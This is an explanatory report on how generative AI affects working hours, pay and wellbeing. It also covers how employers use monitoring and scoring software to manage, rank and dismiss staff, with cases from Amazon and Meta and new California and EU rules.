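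Diaries measure hours well because they capture work done at home in the evening and don't require anyone to guess whether AI made a difference. But the 3.75-hour gap is more than a tenth of the average working week in the sample, and the data end in 2023. In Gallup's data, fewer than 10% of US employees used AI several times a week that year, and about another 10% used it occasionally. If use differed by 20 percentage points between the two groups of occupations, each extra user would have had to work nearly 19 hours more a week to produce the gap.

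Most of the increase must therefore have another cause, such as the changes in office work after the pandemic. Jiang and colleagues found a similar link, of 2.25 hours, from 2004 to 2023, a period mostly before chatbots, and it halved when they compared people within the same occupation. The study is stronger evidence that hours have grown in jobs close to advanced technology than that generative AI caused the growth.

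Evidence from people who used AI suggests the opposite. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed workers in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for email and documents, a different product from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Regular users spent over 3.5 hours less per week on email. The reduction was 1.3 hours among everyone who received access, including people who hardly used it. Time spent in Word did not change significantly, and workers did not seem to take on new responsibilities.

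Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in May and June 2025 for the country's central bank (*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, 2026). Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said that it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them reported hardly any change, and a small group said their tasks took longer.

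| Source | Workers and period | Result | How researchers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | US, 2004–2023 | 3.75 more hours a week in exposed occupations after ChatGPT | Diaries; no data on AI use |
| *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* | Regular Copilot users, published 2025 | Over 3.5 fewer hours a week on email | Software records |
| Suh and Oh | South Korea, mid-2025 | 3.8% less working time | Workers' estimates |
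| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, to December 2024 | No change in hours above 2% | Official records |

US workers' own estimates are also favourable. About a third of those who had used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). These answers are weak evidence of total workload, because a person can save two hours on reports and spend three on a new task.

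Official Danish data on working hours come closest to a direct test, but they would probably miss most of what Ranganathan and Ye saw, because employers rarely record a prompt sent during lunch or from home. Recorded hours may therefore have stayed the same while people did more work in the day and found it harder to stop. To find out, researchers would need time diaries from workers whose AI use they also know.

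### Satisfaction and burnout

Suh and Oh conclude that Korean workers took the gains from AI mainly as leisure on the job. The time workers saved had almost no correlation with how much they produced (0.008), and the share of the working day that users spent on breaks and other idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points. However, that rise looks too small to account for most of a 3.8% time saving. Danish chatbot users, by contrast, mostly spent the time they saved on other tasks.

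Korean workers who saved more time with AI were more satisfied. On a scale from −5 to +5, someone who saved 10% of their time reported a change in satisfaction about 0.4 points higher than someone with the same output who saved none. For the average user, the difference is small, about 0.15 points. It is also uncertain whether saving time caused the higher satisfaction, because people who like a tool may overestimate the time it saves them.

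Whether AI removes the dull parts of a job depends on the job. Suh and Oh asked which tasks gave people a sense of achievement, and found that the share of time spent on these tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. About 70% of a typical user's time saving came from a single task, so it matters a lot whether that task was dull or enjoyable. Of the 156 tasks that enough people reported on, 140 became quicker and ten took longer, including handling customer complaints. This fits the idea that AI helps less with difficult conversations in service work, but it may still benefit service workers, since staff turnover fell in the American call centre that introduced an AI assistant.

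In the largest study of wellbeing, frequent AI users fared better relative to other employees where they saw a clear AI strategy at their organisation. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used Gallup surveys that followed more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. Among employees who saw no clear strategy, frequent AI users reported burnout 0.115 standard deviations higher than others did, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Their engagement (roughly, their commitment to the job) was about the same. Among those who saw a clear strategy, the difference in burnout was about 0.04 standard deviations, and frequent users' engagement was about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

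In these figures, a clear strategy reverses the relationship between frequent AI use and engagement but only nearly eliminates frequent users' extra burnout, although Makridis writes that it tends to reverse both relationships. The results were stronger among people who changed employer. For them, frequent use without a clear strategy was associated with burnout 0.27 higher, and a clear strategy offset most of that difference.

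However, a clear strategy may not be what protects people. Employees seemed to judge whether there was one by how well their managers communicated, and people with good managers are less likely to burn out whatever software they use. Comparing the same people over time partly corrects for this, and doing so reduced the extra engagement associated with a clear strategy from 0.21 to 0.06. Makridis works for Gallup, which sells advice on managing staff and so benefits from the conclusion that managers matter. Only 26% of employees strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy, so most people who use AI often may be working without one.

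*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) reports a survey of 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction but less effort to maintain their own skills. Those who saw it as a rival reported more effort to maintain their skills and more strain. The writers rated themselves at a single point in time, so the differences may arise because happier writers are more willing to collaborate with AI.

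### Pay

ADP payroll records show that US employers have so far adjusted to AI more through employment than through base pay. The Danish study found no effect on earnings.

Workers can be worse off even if their pay stays the same. A support agent who handles 125 requests a week instead of 100 on the same salary earns a fifth less per request. If AI does the extra work, the agent may not mind. If the agent does part of it by working faster or skipping breaks, the employer gets more effort for the same pay. Payroll records don't show which of these happened, so they are weak evidence that workers have lost nothing.

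Jiang and colleagues found higher hourly wages in occupations more exposed to AI, which suggests that workers share in the gains. But for salaried staff, they calculated hourly wages by dividing weekly earnings by the hours people say they usually work. Someone who reports a 40-hour week but works 43.75 hours earns about 9% less per hour than this calculation implies. They also found that working hours grew most where a few employers dominate local hiring, and where competition stops firms from raising prices. Workers in these markets are poorly placed to ask for higher pay or shorter hours.

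Freelancers are more exposed to pay changes because clients can change the price with each new job. Fortune (September 2025) reported that some freelancers were earning premium rates for cleaning up AI output. In Rajpal's 2026 interviews, however, freelancers described lower rates for correcting AI text than for original work. Both accounts rely on what some freelancers said, without earnings records. They can both be right, since a client with urgent, visibly broken work will pay more than one who thinks a draft needs only a quick look.

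Workers paid a lower rate can still earn as much or more if AI speeds up their work enough. A translator paid 10 cents a word who translates 300 words an hour earns $30 an hour. At 6 cents a word for correcting a machine's draft, the translator has to get through 500 words an hour to earn the same. With a good draft, the translator may manage 700 words and earn $42. With a draft that reads well but contains many errors of meaning, the translator may manage only 350 and earn $21.

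The translator also needs clients to send two thirds more text to fill a 30-hour week, because 30 hours of work is now 15,000 words at 500 words an hour, up from 9,000 at the old speed. Cheaper translation may create some of that demand, but other translators are looking for extra work too. And because the client sets the price per word before anyone has read the machine's draft closely, the translator earns less per hour when the draft is poor.

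## Monitoring, scoring and dismissing staff with software

A manager needs figures on what each person does to raise a target or cut a rate, and software can collect far more of them than a supervisor could by watching. Monitoring software, which critics call bossware, records what workers do. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, evaluate, reward, discipline or dismiss workers. *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes AI versions in which a system gathers data on workers, often in real time, and feeds it into a model that either makes a decision or gives information to the person who does.

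### What employers record

Software can log keystrokes, mouse movements and websites visited on office computers, and take screenshots. Warehouse scanners record the time between items. Phone systems store calls, apps report drivers' locations, and some employers collect fingerprints, facial features or voice characteristics. According to UC Riverside's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI*, Amazon tracks its warehouse workers' time on task, sets productivity quotas, films staff and ranks them on game-like leaderboards.

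Supervisors have always watched and timed people, but software does it continuously. Employers can use it to track time in shorter increments, flag infractions that human managers would probably have missed, and automatically add up minor ones, according to *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a report for the National Employment Law Project, a US workers' rights group. If a warehouse worker pauses for five minutes six times a shift, a supervisor would probably ignore each pause, but software can add them up to two and a half hours over a five-day week.

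*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers understand and resist surveillance, notes that monitoring has also spread to better-paid creative and technical jobs that used to have little of it.

### How common it is

In a survey published in 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms had any of 15 kinds of tool that automate or support a manager's work. The table gives the share of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each type.

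| Type of tool | Examples | US | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | setting schedules, assigning tasks | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | work speed, location, tone of calls | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating | targets, rewards, sanctions, leaderboards | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Any of these | | 90% | 79% | 40% |

These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes software without any AI, and a firm counts as an adopter if it has just one tool, even one that only records working time. But more than three quarters of US managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools.

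Workers report somewhat less monitoring. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,273 US workers from July 2024. About 68% said their employer monitored them electronically at least some of the time. Employers used cameras to monitor 45% of workers, and software to track the productivity of 37% and the location of 27%. Among those who regularly used a phone, tablet or computer for work, 52% said their employer monitored how they used it. About 40% had their schedules or tasks assigned automatically.

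The true figure may be higher, because workers can only report monitoring they know about and US employers mostly don't have to disclose it, though some workers may wrongly assume that software is monitoring them. Rates hardly differed by pay or education, but they ranged from 43% in organisations with fewer than ten workers to 88% in those with 1,000 or more. Black workers (82%) and Hispanic workers (73%) reported more monitoring than White workers (65%), which Hertel-Fernandez puts down to the occupations and industries they work in.

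*Bossware Comes to California*, published in October 2026 by the UC Berkeley Labor Center and a coalition of research and labour organisations, describes workers' experiences of such software. According to *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), the report draws on accounts from 25 workers in industries including health care, warehousing, software and cleaning. Lansing concludes from the report that bossware is widespread, especially the kind that collects biometric data. Accounts from 25 people can show that a practice exists in many industries but not how common it is, and some members of the coalition campaign for tighter rules.

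### How a record becomes a score

To turn a record into a score, someone has to decide what to count, over what period, and whom to compare. A simple activity score divides the minutes in which a person touched the keyboard or mouse by the minutes they were logged in. If a lawyer is logged in for eight hours and spends two of them reading a printed contract, the score cannot exceed 75%, even if the reading was the lawyer's most valuable work that day.

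Leave causes a more serious error. Suppose one programmer completes four pieces of work a week through a 13-week quarter, or 52 in all. A colleague takes five weeks of parental leave and completes five a week in the other eight, or 40 in all. If the software divides both totals by 13, the colleague averages 3.1 a week and scores 23% below the first programmer. If it divides by the weeks each person worked, the colleague averages 5.0 and scores 25% above. The faster programmer therefore ranks lower or higher depending on the divisor, and the manager reading the ranking may not know that anyone chose it.

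Dividing by weeks worked doesn't correct every measure. Some accumulate over time, such as the number of AI tokens a person has used or certificates they have earned. Others compare a person with their own recent past, so someone who returns from leave and spends two weeks catching up on messages appears to be performing worse.

Scores also depend on which work a person gets. If an employer installs a chatbot that leaves support agents with only the hard requests, the agents' scores will fall because of that decision.

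### What generative AI adds

Older software could count and time calls, but supervisors had to listen to a call to judge whether the agent handled it well, and they had time for only a few. A generative AI model can read the transcript of every call, email or chat, summarise it and rate it for accuracy or politeness. It can also judge speech as it happens. In 2026 Burger King announced that it was introducing Patty, a chatbot in staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Patty also tells staff when a soda fountain is running low.

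Rating every call removes the element of chance in which calls a supervisor hears. Suppose a supervisor listens to four of an agent's 400 calls each month. An agent who handles 95% of calls well still has a 19% chance that at least one of the four is bad. An agent who handles only 85% well has three times as many bad calls, but a 52% chance that none of the four is bad. If all 400 calls were rated accurately, the better agent would almost always score higher.

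But the software's mistakes also multiply. If it wrongly marks 2% of good calls as rude, an agent who is never rude gets about eight false marks a month. A manager used to sampling four calls might treat eight rude ones as a serious problem. Comparing agents with one another is better than counting marks, but it works only if the errors fall evenly. If the software misjudges a particular accent, or blames the agent for a customer's anger, the same agents score worse every month, and scoring more calls only makes the wrong result look more certain.

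A written summary is also more persuasive than a number. "Was dismissive and failed to resolve the issue" reads like the opinion of someone who heard the call, so a busy manager has little reason to play the recording. A full record can also protect staff. If a customer falsely accuses an agent of shouting, the agent can use the recording to disprove it.

### Who sees the data

The line manager usually sees the scores, and senior executives or human resources may see them ranked across a division. Workers may see their own scores, or may not know they are being scored. Sharing scores more widely adds pressure, as the rankings of AI use at Amazon and Salesforce did.

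Outside companies also receive some of the data. For a study that Northeastern University published with law school centres at Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Columbia, researchers tested nine monitoring platforms, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. They signed up as an employer, set up the service for workers, logged in as an employee and captured everything that the websites and apps sent elsewhere.

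All nine platforms passed on identifying details such as workers' names, email addresses and employers. The researchers recorded 121 instances, with recipients including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Information about online activity, such as web pages visited and device identifiers, went to 145 outside domains, including one owned by the Russian technology company Yandex. A third of the platforms could track a worker's precise location even when the app was in the background, and potentially after the worker had clocked out.

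The team found that the platforms did not clearly disclose this sharing, and that some of it may contradict their own privacy policies. Some recipients provide ordinary services, such as Stripe, which processes payments, and capturing outgoing data doesn't show how recipients used it. The nine platforms also don't represent the whole market. Still, workers can refuse a shopping app that shares data this way much more easily than an app they need to clock in. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reported the findings in August.

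### Meta's recording of staff to train AI agents

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take screenshots on a list of work apps and websites. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to teach AI agents to use a computer as people do, because the models were still poor at things like using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

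Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct, review and help them improve. When an employee asked how to decline the recording, he said this was not possible on a company laptop. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes both remarks from The Verge. Meta said it did not use the data for any other purpose. Two days after the recording began, the company announced it would cut about 10% of its workforce, which led many employees to conclude that they were training their replacements.

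On 12 May flyers appeared in meeting rooms, in toilets and on vending machines at several of Meta's US offices, calling its mouse-tracking programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asking staff to sign a petition. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported that UK employees had begun a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers. Meta replied that its models needed real examples of how people use computers, and that it had safeguards for sensitive information.

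The employees worried that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exclusion, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. Employees can pause the recording before opening a bank statement, but they can't know to pause it before a colleague sends an unexpected message about an illness.

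On 18 June it emerged that more people inside Meta could access some of the recorded data than the company had intended. Meta paused the programme four days later. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that an engineer discovered the problem and that the exposed data included private conversations. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

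By September more than 1,800 people had signed the petition, a little over 2% of Meta's staff before the layoffs. The programme was still suspended on 11 September, and Meta has said that taking part will be optional if it resumes. The company has not explained how it used the data it had already collected. Meta probably introduced the 30-minute pauses because of the protest, but it stopped the recording only after the data leak, so it is hard to say whether the petition alone would have ended it.

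### From a score to a warning, a pay decision or a dismissal

Employers use software to reward workers more often than to punish them. Across the six countries in the OECD survey, 23% of managers said their firms had tools to reward good performance, and 14% said their firms had tools to sanction poor performance. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a worker who misses a bonus that colleagues receive has in effect taken a pay cut.

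Pay can also depend on data that has nothing to do with performance. *Bossware Comes to California* warns of "surveillance wages", where an employer uses predictive analytics to estimate the lowest pay a worker would accept. Víctor Sánchez, whose organisation contributed to the report, told Lansing that it includes workers who lost their jobs and had no clear person to appeal to.

The best-known account of software dismissing people is a 2018 letter from an Amazon lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints about workers' right to organise. A man dismissed from a Baltimore warehouse had claimed that Amazon was retaliating against him for legally protected activity. The lawyer replied that the man had missed his productivity targets, and explained that Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without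 input from supervisors".

The Verge published the letter in April 2019. It showed that Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at that warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018, when the site employed around 2,500 people. The system also measured "time off task", the gaps when a worker was not scanning, and issued warnings when the gaps grew too long. Amazon responded that supervisors could override the system, that the company did not dismiss anyone automatically, and that it first gave struggling workers support, including coaching.

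The letter and the reply can be reconciled. Software can draft a warning or termination notice that takes effect unless a supervisor steps in, and a company can describe that process as automatic or as subject to human control. Saying that no supervisor had been involved helped Amazon in a retaliation case, because software has no motive to punish an organiser, while saying that people were in charge helped it in the press. Amazon did not publish the number of notices that supervisors stopped, which would show which description was more accurate.

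### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

On 13 July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company in a federal court in Oakland, California. They were among the roughly 8,000 people Meta had chosen to lay off that spring. All 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received an adjustment for a disability. They said Meta had used AI to pick them.

*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the complaint against Meta describes a "constellation" of systems that scored and ranked staff. The complaint lists Metamate, an internal AI assistant; "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents; productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, browser history and email; dashboards of AI token use; and AI-assisted performance reviews. The employees say Meta didn't pause these systems while people were on legitimate leave, so their scores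 fell. The complaint says many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on leave (CBS News, *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, 2026).

Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026) reports that the workers suing Meta want reinstatement, back pay and an independent audit of how the company uses AI in layoffs. One woman said she learned of her layoff two days before giving birth. An engineer said his ratings dropped after he took leave for an injury.

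Meta denies the claims. Linh Doan, a human resources director, told the court that business leaders had chosen whom to lay off using documented, neutral criteria, including job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and specialised skills. Doan said that AI had made none of the decisions and that leave and disability had played no part.

On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the layoffs, which took effect from 22 July. He found that the employees had raised "serious questions" but had not shown that they were likely to win. An emergency order also requires harm that money can't repair, and he held that arbitrators could compensate them for lost pay, health insurance and shares. He was more concerned about four employees on visas that Meta sponsored, who had up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. He ordered Meta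 to explain how and why it had selected them, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

In late August, Orrick said the employees were also unlikely to win a longer-lasting order, because the evidence so far did not persuade him that they would succeed (Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He thought arbitration suited the claims better and that the employees could ask for their audit there. Arbitration is private, so the public may never learn how Meta made its list.

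Doan's declaration and the employees' account could both be largely true. People may have drawn up the list, and one criterion was past performance ratings. If leave lowered some of those ratings, a leader who chose the lowest-rated staff would have carried the error into the layoffs without any AI making a decision. Meta's new recording programme could have contributed little because it started only about four weeks before the May layoffs, but the complaint also describes other data from work computers.

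Twenty-six cases can't show that Meta disproportionately laid off people on leave, because some of its 8,000 layoffs would have affected them by chance. If 5% of Meta's staff had taken protected leave in the previous year, a neutral process would have selected about 400 of them. An auditor with access to Meta's personnel files could quickly compare the actual numbers.

### Why a human sign-off may add little

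Amazon and Meta both told their critics that a person makes the decision or can change it. California now requires some human involvement before an employer uses AI to discipline or dismiss someone. How well this protects workers depends on what the person involved knows.

Suppose software flags 50 employees for dismissal, and 20 of the flags are wrong because the software didn't account for leave or harder cases, or used faulty data. A reviewer who sees only the names and scores can't tell which 20 are wrong. If the reviewer rejects five flags at random, about two of those will be wrong. That leaves 45 dismissals, about 18 of them mistaken, so the error rate is still about 40%. A reviewer who checks leave records and talks to each person's manager might find 15 of the 20 mistakes. Then 35 people lose their jobs, five of them wrongly, and the error rate falls to about 14%.

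Checking the 50 cases takes about four hours at five minutes each, but two and a half working weeks at two hours each. An employer that bought the software to save managers' time may not want them to spend that long on proper checks.

Reviewers also have more reason to agree with the software than to overrule it. A reviewer who keeps an employee with a low score has to justify the decision and will look foolish if the employee does badly, while one who approves the dismissal can point to the score. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who used these tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. Nearly two thirds reported at least one such problem.

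Seeing a score first can also change how a person reads the rest of the file. After a low score, a gap in someone's record looks like idleness. A reviewer who starts with the file might instead ask what happened that month. The US recruiters who used an AI-written scoring sheet without noticing an item that didn't belong on it also made decisions in this formal sense.

A human sign-off is a better safeguard when the reviewer knows the work, sees the underlying records, hears from the employee before deciding and can overrule the software without a penalty. An employer could test the review by having a second person judge a sample of cases without seeing the score, or by planting a few known errors among the flagged cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is also useful, but a rate near zero could mean either that the software is excellent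 or that reviewers are approving its results without checking them.

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. American managers tended to think the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to say the tools had no effect on it or increased it. These are managers' opinions of their own judgement, and none had to check which of their decisions were wrong.

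### Stress and injuries

Workers under heavy monitoring report worse conditions. Hertel-Fernandez compared people whose employers tracked their productivity electronically all the time with people whose employers never did.

| US workers, July 2024 | Tracked all the time | Never tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Work faster than is healthy or safe | 46% | 15% |
| Feel anxious at work | 53% | 41% |
| Injured at work in the past year | about 9% | about 4% |
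| Injury needed medical attention | 7% | 2% |
| Injury needed time off | 5% | under 1% |

Employers may track people most closely in jobs that were already fast and dangerous, such as warehouse work. After Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for the characteristics of workers and workplaces, the injury rates still differed, at 9.6% and 5.2%. But only about 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, had been injured, so the injury comparisons are based on few cases. The difference in pace is much larger and more reliable.

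The reason for monitoring seemed to matter a great deal. Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used it to discipline people, 57% said they worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. Monitoring had no relationship with pace or injuries where workers thought it was used to keep them safe or help them improve. Workers who distrust their employer may answer more negatively about both its motives and their pace of work, which would exaggerate this pattern. Unionised workers were more likely than others to report being monitored (85% against 64%). They were also much more likely to say that monitoring protected health and safety (65% against 37%), perhaps because unions had negotiated over its purpose.

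Some monitoring can help. Hertel-Fernandez gives the examples of location trackers with panic buttons for hotel housekeepers, cameras that warn machine operators of danger, and badges that remind hospital staff to wash their hands.

Some evidence suggests that productivity tracking contributes to injuries in Amazon's warehouses, but it is disputed. A Washington Post investigation found injury rates well above those at other warehouse companies and linked part of the difference to the tracking. Washington state's labour inspectors cited Amazon after concluding that its practices, including the tracking, forced people to work at unsafe speeds, but a judge later cleared the company of those citations.

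In another survey, cited in California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026), 56% of monitored workers felt stressed at work, compared with 40% of others. Among remote workers, EU-OSHA links constant monitoring to less autonomy, more intense work and mistrust between staff and managers.

### Does monitoring raise output?

There is little sign that monitoring usually raises output, which some employers might accept higher stress to get. The California Labor Lab says that research has not found electronic monitoring to improve performance. Ravid and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion when they pooled 94 samples in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*. They found that monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, though workers' attitudes were better where employers were open about it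 and intruded less. An average across so many tools and jobs can hide cases where monitoring does improve performance, and most of the studies predate software that can rate every conversation.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 restaurants that adopted theft-detection software at different dates, comparing those that had it with those that did not yet. Staff theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the value of what staff had been stealing. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently rather than from replacing them. Servers also earned more in tips by selling honestly.

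The restaurant software looked for signs of theft in the till records, and servers who stopped stealing could earn more by selling more. Keystrokes and active minutes are much less closely tied to what an office employer wants, so staff can raise them without doing anything useful, much as Amazon's developers did with AI tokens. Generative AI's ratings of every call measure the quality of work more closely than keystroke counts do, so they may be more likely to raise output, provided that the ratings are right.

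## Laws and union agreements that limit employers' use of AI

No law written for the purpose stops most US employers from using software to monitor, score or dismiss staff. California has gone furthest towards changing that. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed four bills on AI at work sponsored by the state's union federation. He had signed others earlier that month. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called it "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). The EU started regulating earlier and allows much larger fines.

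| Decision | Rule | Who must comply | From | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal and discipline | California SB 947 | public and private employers | 1 July 2027 | $500 per violation |
| Monitoring emotions and nerves | California AB 1883 | public and private employers | 1 January 2027 | up to $500 per violation |
| Monitoring in bathrooms | California AB 1331 | public and private employers | 1 January 2027 | up to $500 per violation |
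| Monitoring emotions | EU AI Act | employers in the EU | 2 February 2025 | up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Mass layoffs | California SB 951 | workplaces with 75 or more staff | 1 January 2027 | up to $500 a day |
| Managing platform workers | EU Platform Work Directive | ride-hailing, delivery and similar platforms | national laws due by 2 December 2026 | set mostly by each country |

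Only SB 947 sets its own start date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that the January dates are California's default for new laws. The first three California laws exempt some aircraft and defence work that falls under federal rules or contracts.

### Dismissal and discipline

The final text of SB 947, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a person's judgement. An employer may not rely solely on such software to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on it, a person must corroborate the result. The employer may not use a result that this person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

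The reviewer can check a score against personnel files, samples of work, managers' evaluations, peer reviews or interviews. The reviewer may also use the data that produced the score, but that is a much weaker check. If a programmer's total is low because the software counted five weeks of parental leave as idle time, those records will produce the same low total. A manager's evaluation is no better a check if the manager had already seen the score.

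An employer that relied primarily on software must say so in a separate written notice when it tells the employee of the decision. The notice must confirm that a person reviewed the result and name someone the employee can contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the software used. This might reveal the leave error, though only after the decision.

In a legal case, once it is clear that the employer used such software, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This matters because employees rarely have access to the evidence. Meta, for example, holds nearly all the records of how it chose people for layoffs. It is unclear whether SB 947 would cover a case like Meta's, because the law doesn't define "termination decision" or specify whether choosing people for a mass layoff counts as one.

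The fine is small, at $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 45 people on scores alone, at one violation each, would owe $22,500. Checking 50 flagged cases for two hours each would cost about $7,500 at $75 an hour. The fine alone would therefore deter only an employer that saw at least a one-in-three chance of getting caught. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which may worry employers more.

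SB 947 is a second attempt at SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), he said he shared its author's concerns but found the rules overly broad. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that he also objected to "unfocused" notification rules. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the new version in February 2026, and legislators narrowed it further before passing it. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' right to sue for damages and replaced a copy of the worker's last 12 months of data with a description. They also changed "worker" to "employee" and took out most references to "deactivation", the usual word for removing someone from an app, so the law probably doesn't cover self-employed drivers.

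EU workers have had a similar right since 2018. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. When such a decision is allowed, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to Uber, which had cut off several drivers over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. Courts can therefore examine whether a human review was more than a formality, at least when workers have the means to bring a case.

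The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who get work through an app, including most self-employed ones. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. Workers can ask for a review and should get an answer within two weeks. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while workers are off duty. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. If a country misses the deadline, workers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

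An office worker whose employer uses the same kind of software has no such protection. In December 2025 the European Parliament, which cannot propose laws itself, asked the European Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers, including a requirement that humans make decisions on hiring, dismissal and pay. The Commission had begun consulting unions and employers that month on a planned Quality Jobs Act, which could include such rules.

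### Monitoring

The EU AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its agents are angry, but the ban does not cover software that judges mood from written text alone. The ban therefore probably does not apply to an employer that uses AI to rate the tone of every email.

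California's counterpart, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI-based monitoring to recognise or predict a person's emotional state or to collect data from the nervous system, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). The law isn't limited to biometric data, so it may also cover email and chat. However, it does not define "emotional state", and software that is hard to classify is already in use. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care provider Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. An employer could argue that such a score rates how she speaks, not what she feels. Counting how often a cashier says "please" is almost certainly still legal.

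An earlier draft also covered inferences from the way people walk and inferences about whether they were taking part in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. The final law leaves out both. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the practices targeted by the draft "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". SB 947 partly covers inferences about protected activity, since it forbids employers to use software to predict that someone will exercise their legal rights and then act against them.

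AB 1331 shrank even more and now bans monitoring only in bathrooms. The version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)* also covered locker rooms, break rooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias. The law firm Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026) notes that California already prohibited audio and video recording in bathrooms. The new law therefore mainly extends the ban to other devices, such as location trackers, which employees can usually leave outside. But the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) still lets an employer check when someone enters and leaves, so a warehouse could apparently keep counting long bathroom visits as time off task.

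None of these rules limits the most common kinds of monitoring, such as keystroke logs, screenshots, scanner rates and token dashboards. In Britain, the Labour Party promised in 2024 to require employers to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives over new surveillance technology. The government's 2026 consultation has not yet led to such a duty. For now, the main limit on British employers is data protection law, which requires them to tell staff about monitoring and keep it proportionate.

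### Layoffs

SB 951 adds to the notice that California employers already have to give before large layoffs. An employer that lays off 50 or more people within 30 days at a workplace with at least 75 staff must notify those workers and the state 60 days ahead. If AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing jobs, the notice must also give the number, occupation and location of those layoffs, the work the technology will take over, and the type of technology (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The state will publish summaries every quarter.

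These questions are much better than New York's tick box because an employer has to name the work that AI will do. But employers still decide for themselves whether AI was a substantial cause, and those that prefer not to mention AI can cite restructuring.

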